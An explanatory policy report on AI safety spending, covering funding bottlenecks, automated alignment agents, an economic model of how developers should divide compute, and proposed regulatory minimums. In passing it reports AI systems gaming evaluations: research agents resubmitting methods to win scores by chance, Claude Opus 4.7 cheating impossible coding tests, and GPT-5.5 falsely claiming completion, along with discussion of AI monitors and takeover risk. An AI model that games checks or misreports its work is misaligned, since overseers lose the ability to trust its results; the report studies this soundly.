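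Shulman and Thornley warn against basing public policy on concern for future generations, even though that concern would favour preventing extinction. The argument that future people matter enormously implies that society should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments cannot accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Governments can also use it to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which compete for the same money.

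### From national output to a company's budget

A finding that society should spend 1% of its output on reducing AI risk doesn't mean that an AI company should spend 1% of its budget on safety, because society's output is far larger than a company's budget. One per cent of US output is more than six times what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had devoted all their compute to safety, at their latest rates of spending they would have spent about $90 billion a year, or 0.3% of US output.

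Governments could also spend much of society's budget on work that AI companies don't do, such as protecting against biological attacks, inspecting data centres or negotiating treaties. Converting the national figure into a company's share would require deciding how much of the work needs frontier models and the people who build them, how to divide that part among the companies, and who should pay. If a government paid a developer to do safety research, the developer's safety share would rise even though its owners gave up nothing.

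A developer also faces a different choice from the one in Jones's model, where society funds safety by consuming less. A developer can take chips from its customers, which is similar, or from capability research, which delays better models and whatever they would have provided. Gan includes both options and finds that the best timing can differ from the timing in models of the whole economy. In some of those models, society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer. In Gan's main scenario, compute taken from customers for safety should be highest early on, relative to the compute customers keep, because early knowledge reduces all later risks. A developer that spent the same percentage every year would miss that advantage even if its total were right.

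## Whether more money would buy more safety

Jones's budgets depended on a guess about the marginal return on safety spending, the extra safety gained from the next unit of money, staff or compute. That return depends on more than how small the current budget is.

Suppose a company divides 100 units of research budget as Anthropic did in July 2026, with 94 for capability and 6 for safety. Suppose also that spending x units on safety removes a fraction 1 − e^(−x/c) of the risk that money can remove. The constant c is larger for problems that take more money to solve. The table uses three invented values of c.

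| Type of problem | c | Removable risk gone after 6 units | Removed by the seventh unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 1.5 | 98% | 0.9 percentage points |
| Responds well to money | 20 | 26% | 3.6 points |
| Hardly responds to money | 200 | 3% | 0.5 points |

The gap between the two budgets is the same in every row. If one more unit of capability research is worth as much as removing 2 points of risk, the company should move that unit to safety only in the middle row. A low return on safety spending can mean that the work is almost finished or that nobody knows how to do it.

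Comparisons between charitable causes have the same weakness. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. A neglected field is more likely to contain good projects that nobody has funded, but funders still have to find them.

Research also needs several inputs at once. If 100 researchers can each handle ten experiments a month, and each experiment costs $50,000, the team can spend at most $50 million a month on experiments. More money buys more experiments up to that amount, but beyond it the company has to hire more people first.

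### Researchers, mentors and grantmakers

In late 2025 MATS, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said there were plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, even where funding was available. Organisations therefore mostly hired people who could work alone, which left juniors with few places to gain experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of evidence on hiring, also found a strong supply of young researchers but a shortage of senior ones.

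MATS calls its findings impressions rather than a quantitative study. It asks for donations in the same post, so it gains if funders worry about talent. But a surplus of junior people is an awkward finding for an organisation that trains them. Not every vacancy came from a shortage of people, as some large organisations had room to grow but their own headcount rules stopped them.

More money increases the number of safety researchers only slowly. A higher salary may only move a senior researcher from one safety team to another, but recruiting from capability research, as Anthropic did in November 2026, adds to the total number working on safety.

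Charitable funding for the field has meanwhile grown much faster than its workforce. The nine funders with figures for both years in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $540 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, although many of the figures are best guesses and some money may be counted twice. The workforce grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, according to McAleese's estimates.

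Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, wrote in a May post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published under the name lukeprog, that it expected to direct about $1 billion to AI grants in 2026. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

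The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced, and in a comment on the post he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He asked why a funder with so much money had not already given it to them. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may want money from other donors, may be competing with better-funded organisations for further funding, or may be waiting for someone to investigate its request.

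Both could be right, because the five grants would total $50 million, or 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give. Finding good uses for the other 95% is harder. Muehlhauser's team increasingly identifies a missing project and then searches for someone to found it, which takes far more staff time than answering applications. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from December 2025, lists such projects, including technology for verifying international AI treaties.

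The shortage also depends on how carefully funders investigate grants. Coefficient Giving could spend faster by investigating less, but it would make more bad grants. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, said in the same discussion that funders in the field already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

Some money is more useful because of who gives it. A conservative policy group gains credibility from conservative donors. Many groups also want less than half of their funds to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept another from Coefficient Giving's main funder. For reasons like these, Coefficient Giving said it could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as that funder's marginal AI safety grants. The estimate predates most of the growth in 2026, and it comes from an organisation that wants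 to advise those donors.

### Compute for experiments

University researchers have little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. A typical respondent could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A grant can fix this quickly if the researchers know how to use the compute it buys.

Yet an older survey of more than 500 AI researchers, reported in *Resource Democratization*, found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. This suggests that compute is not the main limit everywhere. But researchers choose projects that fit the equipment they have, so a survey of their difficulties may miss experiments they never considered.

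Testing the strongest models is expensive even for specialists. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that bigger tests use so much compute that their cost is becoming prohibitive. Materials for a test can also be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said it would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

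OpenAI's Superalignment team had senior leaders and a research plan but, by most accounts, could not get the compute it had been promised. With more compute, it could probably have done more research in 2023 and 2024, but that does not mean every safety team is short of compute now.

### Access to the strongest models

Like the British institute, other outside testers depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". A bigger grant would not remove that dependence, but a law requiring access could.

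Most published safety research does not need access to frontier models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* collected 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 and used a language model to rate how much each one's main result depended on frontier models. The language model could score 477.

| Group | Frontier models unnecessary | Stronger models helped | Frontier models necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
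| All scored work | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Work involving a frontier developer | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Work from other known organisations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

These figures probably understate how much a lack of access to frontier models limits safety research, because researchers who can't get access don't publish the papers that would have required it. Even so, funders can pay for plenty of research without a company's permission. None of the theoretical work needed frontier models, and 86.5% of the interpretability papers neither needed them nor gained much from stronger ones. The need was most common in research on controlling and monitoring models, at 8.9% of papers, because a weak model may be unable to bypass the safeguards being tested.

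### Agreed research problems

Capability researchers can usually tell whether an idea worked by training a model and checking its score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out that alignment is different because nobody can safely put a very capable model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Alignment researchers must use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger.

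Experts can disagree about that judgement for years, and a popular approach can receive a lot of money before it produces disappointing results. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report in which a Google DeepMind team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, after poor results on practical tasks. The work was still useful if it stopped others from repeating it, but doubling its budget might only have produced the same results sooner.

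Extra funding helps most when someone has a promising research question. The organisations that MATS interviewed currently want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. Most of the technical organisations expect that people who can invent new programmes will become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine work.

### Ten failures and a team of AI researchers

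If AI agents can do safety research, a company could buy more of it without finding more senior people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised this possibility in April. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested it on ten faults:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data
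- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting loopholes in a goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They shared results with each other. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

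Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43% instead of 63%. If it did not improve one of the benchmarks, it would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

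Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

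Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the volunteers could not see their scores and revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, though some might have after a small correction. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring raised it. The researchers add that their volunteers may not have been the strongest in the field.

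In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents' lead depends heavily on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. The agents covered 85% of the distance and the human ideas averaged 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

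They also ran 30 searches that started from the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, since every search began with a review of published research that people had largely produced.

In a further experiment, closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the scores are weak evidence about faults the audit did not cover.

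### Turning compute into safety

These agents turn compute into safety progress cheaply when a benchmark can measure the fault. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid their human volunteers $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips used for training. Each agent used one chip, and an academic with four equally fast chips could run 192 of the half-hour training sessions in a day.

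At these prices, a thousand such searches would cost about $1 million in agent time, a very small part of a large developer's budget. Developers could usefully spend much more if agents could also tackle faults that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, because each experiment would be long and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capability in that case, since capability researchers get feedback more easily. Capability research also benefits from automation, and the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that better models help build their successors faster.

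Checking the results could soon cost more than producing them. The agents in the main study proposed 1,601 methods. Suppose a person needed an hour to check each one. That would take 40 working weeks and cost about $240,000 at the volunteers' rate. The researchers instead used AI monitors, which found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

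### When nobody can check the results

Bowkis and colleagues consider research that no benchmark can score, such as an overall judgement that the next model is safe. They argue that automated research could produce a convincing but false judgement even if the AI agents were not deceptive. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers may not know to look for them.

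Large amounts of research would not necessarily help, because agents built from the same model may share the same errors. Suppose each of ten studies has an even chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If there is a 10% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption and miss it together, that chance rises to about 10%. Paying for a hundred more studies based on that assumption would not bring it below 10%. It might even make people less safe, if a company relied on the reassuring results to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

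Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't estimate how often it would. They acknowledge that human research contains undetected errors too, but cite some worrying behaviour in existing models. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

Chen and colleagues accept the concern and chose their ten faults partly because they could use benchmarks to test whether a method worked. More money could therefore be well spent on ways to check research that has no such benchmark. For example, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use agents to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents problems that people have already solved, so that reviewers know the right answer.

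### The case that present spending is enough

Someone could accept that AI is dangerous and still think developers spend enough on safety, because much safety work may take place in ordinary engineering. The engineers who build a model also test it, make it reliable and fix its faults, and they know the product better than a separate research team. A separate team may also publish ideas that never reach a product. MATS found that putting a safety idea into a working model without making the model worse at other tasks takes senior software engineers, and that outsiders cannot study this work. A company with a small safety research budget might therefore still be doing a lot for safety.

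But engineers mostly fix faults that someone has noticed, so someone has to look deliberately for faults that a model would hide. MATS also describes research and implementation as separate jobs, with one supplying ideas to the other. Even if ordinary engineering makes models safe, a company could still do more of it. The argument therefore helps a company decide where to spend money more than how much to spend.

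Others would rather release models early and correct them. They argue that nobody can predict in a laboratory what millions of users will do, and that research on imagined dangers will often solve the wrong problem. Releasing a modest model, in their view, exposes its real faults while they are still small, and developers can use what they learn to make the next model safer. Bowkis and colleagues agree that most sciences progress by making mistakes and correcting them. For faults that users can notice and survive, such as sycophancy or invented facts, few approaches would work better.

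Correcting mistakes as they appear works badly when the first serious mistake is irreversible or happens before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote after the Hugging Face break-in that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already", Axios reports. OpenAI corrected its systems afterwards, but another company had already been attacked. Correcting mistakes also requires spending on monitoring, so people who favour this approach have a reason to want a larger safety budget, if that budget includes monitoring.

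A third argument is that better models make safety work easier, so a company can do more for safety by advancing capability. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Anthropic argued the same year that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems. The August study is good evidence for part of this view, since the agents doing the alignment research were advanced models. Weaker models may also lack some dangerous behaviours, in which case early research on those behaviours would be guesswork.

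If better models make each dollar of safety work more productive, however, that is often a reason to spend more on it. Coefficient Giving drew this conclusion about its own grants, saying it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research and was trying to catch up. Most of the research also doesn't have to wait for better models, since few of the published results needed a frontier model. Altman himself added that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress.

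The last objection is that spending on speculative risks diverts money from helping people AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by biased software or people whose private data a chatbot reveals. These harms are easier to measure than the chance of extinction, and some have known remedies. Many also arise at organisations other than the frontier developers. Miriam Vogel of EqualAI told Axios that most people encounter AI through organisations such as banks and social media platforms, which use AI systems but do not build them. Better alignment research at Anthropic would do little to stop a bank from using a model carelessly.

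The two kinds of work overlap more than this objection allows, since social bias, privacy violations and hallucination were among the ten faults in the August study. A developer could also pay for both by spending less on capability research. A donor who gave less to AI safety might not give the difference to victims of biased software. The conflict is greater for a public body with a fixed budget, because its few experts can't investigate unfair hiring software while they are testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

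## Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power

A developer that wants to do more safety research can take computing power from its customers or from capability research. Safety researchers get the same chips either way, but the choice affects what customers lose and how soon more dangerous models arrive. In a November 2026 preprint, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out which option sacrifices less.

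In his model, a regulator decides how a single developer divides its compute. The regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It can reduce service to customers by no more than a fixed amount and delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months. The limit on delay represents the risk that a rival could overtake a developer that waits too long.

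### How the model works

Compute has three uses, and their shares add up to one:

x + s + i = 1

Capability research gets x, safety research gets s, and customers get i. Without regulation, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over the same stretch as in Gan's model of competing labs, from automated coding to AI that surpasses human experts. An unregulated developer covers it in 18 months, at a pace of

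φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. The term φ(F) reflects the research speedup from better models, and it rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace of research depends on research compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so the pace scales with the square root of that compute. Halving x therefore slows research to √0.5, or about 71%, of its former pace.

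Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays completion by only 4.1 months, from month 18 to month 22.1. At 71% of the speed, the work would take about 25.5 months if compute stayed constant, but compute keeps growing, so a slower developer has more chips for the later stages.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Each month adds

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)]

The first half inside the brackets is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Knowledge lowers the monthly risk of catastrophe, which is

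[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the risk from every later model to 36% of what it would have been.

The term h(F) is the monthly risk of having a model of a given capability, which arises because each month gives the model more chances to act against its makers' intentions. k(F) is the risk of moving up a step in capability, which arises because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Suppose, for illustration, that running a model carries a 1% risk per month and training its successor adds 3%. If the developer waits four months between models instead of two, the risk from running the model rises from about 2% to 4%, while the training risk stays at 3%. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time to offset the added risk.

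The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly risks, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the chance is 75%. Three-quarters of the hazard comes in just the last three months, when capability rises through the second half of the scale.

### What each source costs

In the baseline, the regulator may take 11.5% of the services that customers would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The value of services grows with the square root of customers' compute, so their compute can be cut by a larger proportion. Customers' share can fall from 45% to 35.2%, and safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%.

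Gan then considers what would be lost by giving safety research one more percentage point of computing power. Taking it from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but delays no model. Taking it from capability research delays completion by about three days. This gives knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but also exposes people to each model for longer. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so taking the point from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge, and taking the point from customers would reduce hazard more.

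Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. How much the wait for chips hurts them depends on how many they could use. When the research finishes, customers' share of the computing power would jump to 95% if they could use all the chips, but would stay at 45% if the chips suited only training. The unmet demand for Anthropic's compute suggests that customers could use freed chips, but the company warns in its prospectus that it may be left with hardware poorly suited to its needs.

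The table, calculated from Gan's figures, shows the effect of one more percentage point for safety research.

| Where the point comes from | Services lost | Fall in cumulative hazard | Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 1.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% |

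Taking computing power from customers sacrifices less per unit of hazard than taking it from capability research if customers can use all the freed chips, and more if they can use none. The sacrifice is the same for both sources when completion would raise customers' services by 34%. Services grow with the square root of compute, so a 34% rise takes about 1.8 times as much compute, which would bring customers' share from 35.2% to 63.5%.

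Gan's threshold is 63.5%. If customers would get more than that share of the compute after completion, they would lose so much from delay that they do better to give up some compute now. Below that share, it is better to take the compute from capability research.

The threshold rises as the regulator takes more from customers, because each chip they still have becomes more valuable to them. It reaches 95% when the regulator may take 30.2% of services, which would leave customers with 22% of the compute. Beyond that point, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use every freed chip.

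### Why safety research should come early

The earlier safety knowledge is gained, the more of the period's risk it can reduce. Early safety research also takes less away from customers, because one per cent of the compute at the start is an eighth as many chips as in month 18, and the models running on them are weaker. Gan discounts later services by 3% a year, which favours waiting, but this effect is much smaller.

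The best schedule he finds has 12 stages. It starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers that share at each stage, returning to 5% halfway up the capability scale. His timetable puts that point at about month 15 of 18, so the "early" spending on safety lasts for most of the 18 months. A simpler schedule puts 25.8% into safety research for about a year and 5% after that.

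The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of much of Gan's scenario, argues for a late delay instead, because the most capable models are the most dangerous to rush and can also help with alignment. In Gan's best schedules, any large cuts to capability research come at the start, because an early delay gives knowledge more time to grow before every later model, and the models in use during the delay are still fairly safe.

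This disagreement depends largely on how much safety research benefits from better models. In Gan's baseline, the most capable model makes capability research ten times as fast for the same compute but doesn't make safety research more productive. The assumption about safety research looks too pessimistic, since AI agents can already find ways to correct some alignment faults. But safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period to reverse his advice, and even that might not be enough, because knowledge gained late in the period has little remaining risk to reduce.

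*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes an extreme case of early safety research, in which the developer puts all its compute into safety research before it starts developing more capable models. Compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts capability development a year late can follow the original research timetable with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In one version, the developer also puts the rest of its compute into safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than in Gan's baseline, but customers get nothing for two years.

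### How much the risk falls

At the baseline limit on lost services, the 12-stage schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without taking any computing power from capability research. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the schedule lowers it to 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases. The table shows the results for a 75% starting risk and different limits on lost services.

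| Limit on lost services | Customers give up compute, constant shares | Customers give up compute, 12 stages | Both may give up compute, and customers can use the freed chips | Both may give up compute, but customers can't use the freed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The last two columns also use 12 stages. At the smallest limit, the timing of safety research matters much more than the source of its computing power. Moving the research earlier lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points without taking more from customers, while allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one more point. The source becomes important when the regulator is willing to take much more from customers. Even then, the lowest risk in the table is about one in seven.

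### Testing the threshold

Gan varies the assumptions to see how the threshold changes. In most of his tests, if the threshold is above 95%, capability research is the cheaper source no matter how many freed chips customers can use. If the threshold is below the customers' original share, customers are the cheaper source even if they can use none of the freed chips.

| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source |
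|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Depends on the freed chips |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research pace responds less to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research pace rises in proportion to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
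| Value of services rises more slowly with compute (exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.5) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Value of services rises faster with compute (exponent of 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |
| Full-speed development takes 9 or 36 months | about 61% | Depends on the freed chips |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed is anywhere from 5% to 90% | 63.5% | Depends on the freed chips |

People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore still agree on where the compute should come from. Agreement would be harder if they disagreed about how far compute speeds up research or how much customers value it.

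Capability research's starting share of compute is easier to check against a real company. If that share is above 64%, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, whatever customers could do with the freed chips. A developer with so much compute in research loses little progress by giving some up, while its customers have little to spare. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 62% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the 2026 figure that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

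That conclusion could easily change, because not all of the 73% is research. If a seventh of it were idle or running safety filters, as in the sample disclosure described earlier, research would have at most 63%, just below the cut-off. The answer for a single company can also change quickly. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

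Evidence on prices also points towards capability research. Gan cites short-run estimates in which a 1% fall in the price of using language models raises use by just over 1%. In his model, a response this weak means that customers would gain little from a lot of extra compute, so they lose little by waiting for it. He warns that customers may respond more strongly in the long run.

In the model, total compute grows at the same rate however much of it customers receive, but in practice their payments help a developer buy more chips. Taking compute from customers could therefore leave less for every use later, which is another reason to take it from capability research instead. But a developer whose models improve more slowly may lose customers to its rivals. Gan acknowledges that a full account would have to include revenue and investment.

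### Guesses behind the results

The AI Futures Project suggested that strict risk limits, enforced with the help of outside assessors, might reduce a 75% chance of an AI takeover to about 40%. It offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment would be. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to bring the risk down that far.

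The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends on a guess about how well safety research works and is not evidence that the research works. If the pause brought the risk down to 30%, the 12-stage schedule would reach 43% instead of 51%, and if the pause brought it down only to 50%, the schedule would reach 58%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

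Gan also tries making safety research a quarter as productive while keeping the models' underlying dangers the same. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is then 98%, and raising safety's share of compute to 14.5% lowers it only to 97%. It would then hardly matter whether customers or capability research gave up the compute.

Gan bases his finding that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share in advance on tests of 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten versions where safety research does not also advance capability, the fixed rule leaves the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule he tested, at the baseline limit. In the other three, where it does advance capability, the difference can reach 5.9 points. Safety research then brings better models sooner, and these make up for some of the services customers lose, so a regulator that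 knew this in advance could have put more compute into safety research.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when development is complete, perhaps because the final system can help align its successors. If the final system instead remained as dangerous to run as on its first day, except as safety research reduced the risk, a constant safety share of 14.5% would leave a 99% chance of catastrophe. The threshold would rise only slightly, to 65.8%.

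Competition between labs also limits what safety research can achieve. In his paper on competing labs, Gan finds that making every lab put 25% of its compute into safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54% if the labs kept racing, and to about 4% if they coordinated their pace.

The paper on customers and capability research doesn't appear to have a peer-reviewed version. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output himself. His numerical checks are extensive, but he notes that they can't show whether his assumptions about the dangers or the returns to safety research are right.

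Gan notes that Anthropic's one-week estimate of its safety share relied on best-effort labels. A regulator would need much better records to enforce a schedule that changes at a dozen levels of capability.

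## Fixed minimum shares and standards based on results

A regulator that wanted to enforce a division of compute like the ones in Gan's model could require every large developer to put at least a fixed fraction of its resources into safety. Or it could let each developer choose its own division, but prohibit training or releasing a model until the developer had shown that the model was safe enough.

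### A third of research budgets

The best-known minimum is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. These budgets exclude the cost of serving customers. Work that counts towards the third includes alignment and interpretability, but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. The proposal includes no penalty for companies that ignore it.

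Bengio and colleagues argue that training bigger models will not solve these problems, so someone has to work on them directly. Because few people have done so, extra work may achieve a lot. They also think preparing too early would do far less harm than being unprepared, though they admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

These are good reasons to spend much more than companies do now, but they would support a fifth or a half just as well as a third. Hinton had argued in interviews earlier in 2023 for roughly equal effort on safety and capability. The 2024 paper calls a third "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", although a company that spent the rest on capability would spend twice as much on it as on safety. To derive an exact share, one would need to know the marginal return on safety spending, which nobody has measured.

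A round number can still be useful, because competitors who agree to spend more need a figure to check one another against. But a sudden jump to a third would probably waste money. Anthropic would have to move 27 of every 100 units of research compute from capability to safety. In the earlier dollar illustration, a third of its research compute would have cost about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, which is more than what nine charitable funders together expected to give to the whole field that year. A company could instead double its safety share, see what the extra work achieved, and decide whether to go further.

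### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project suggested much stricter minimums in August 2026. In its example, each frontier company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. The main aim is to slow capability research, and the safety minimum would direct some of the freed compute to safety research.

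The table applies both proposals to the lab at the start of Gan's model, using compute as a stand-in for the whole research budget. The last column assumes, as Gan does, that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute.

| Rule | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 45% | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| A third of research compute for safety | 45% | 36.7% | 18.3% | 86% |
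| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 5% | 25% | 32% |
| The same, if safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would | 70% | 5% | 25% | 45% |

The last row uses the AI Futures Project's own assumption about spillover.

Requiring publication is meant to discourage companies from labelling capability research as safety research. A company that did this would pay the full cost of the research and share the benefits with all its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what it was for.

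One drawback of requiring publication is that a company would keep its best code out of the published experiments, so the research might reveal less about its real models. The AI Futures Project would exempt code that reveals a model's design and let researchers ask auditors for other exemptions. Publication also weakens the project's argument that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones by giving them less to copy. The project would start the minimum share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability work, and raise it if the research proved useful.

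The minimum for customers has a loophole too. A developer could sell model use to an outside firm, buy back the text the firm generated, train on it, and still count the original sale as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed limiting capability research instead, for example to 15% of compute. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up stronger rules.

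A cap on capability research gives a company no reason to invent pointless safety projects, because the company can use its remaining compute for customers or leave it idle. But Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so the rule could discourage some useful safety work. For example, a company near its cap could train models on human feedback only by giving up other experiments.

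### A tax on chips

A government could also tax AI and fund safety work itself. As Gan notes, Jones ends his paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, should fund safety research. If buyers spent a hypothetical $300 billion a year on these chips, a 1% tax would raise $3 billion, about 34 times the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

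Officials could calculate a tax on AI companies from their sales alone, so companies would gain nothing by relabelling their research. The revenue could fund researchers who don't depend on a developer. They would still need access to developers' models for some work, though, and funders already struggle to find enough good projects.

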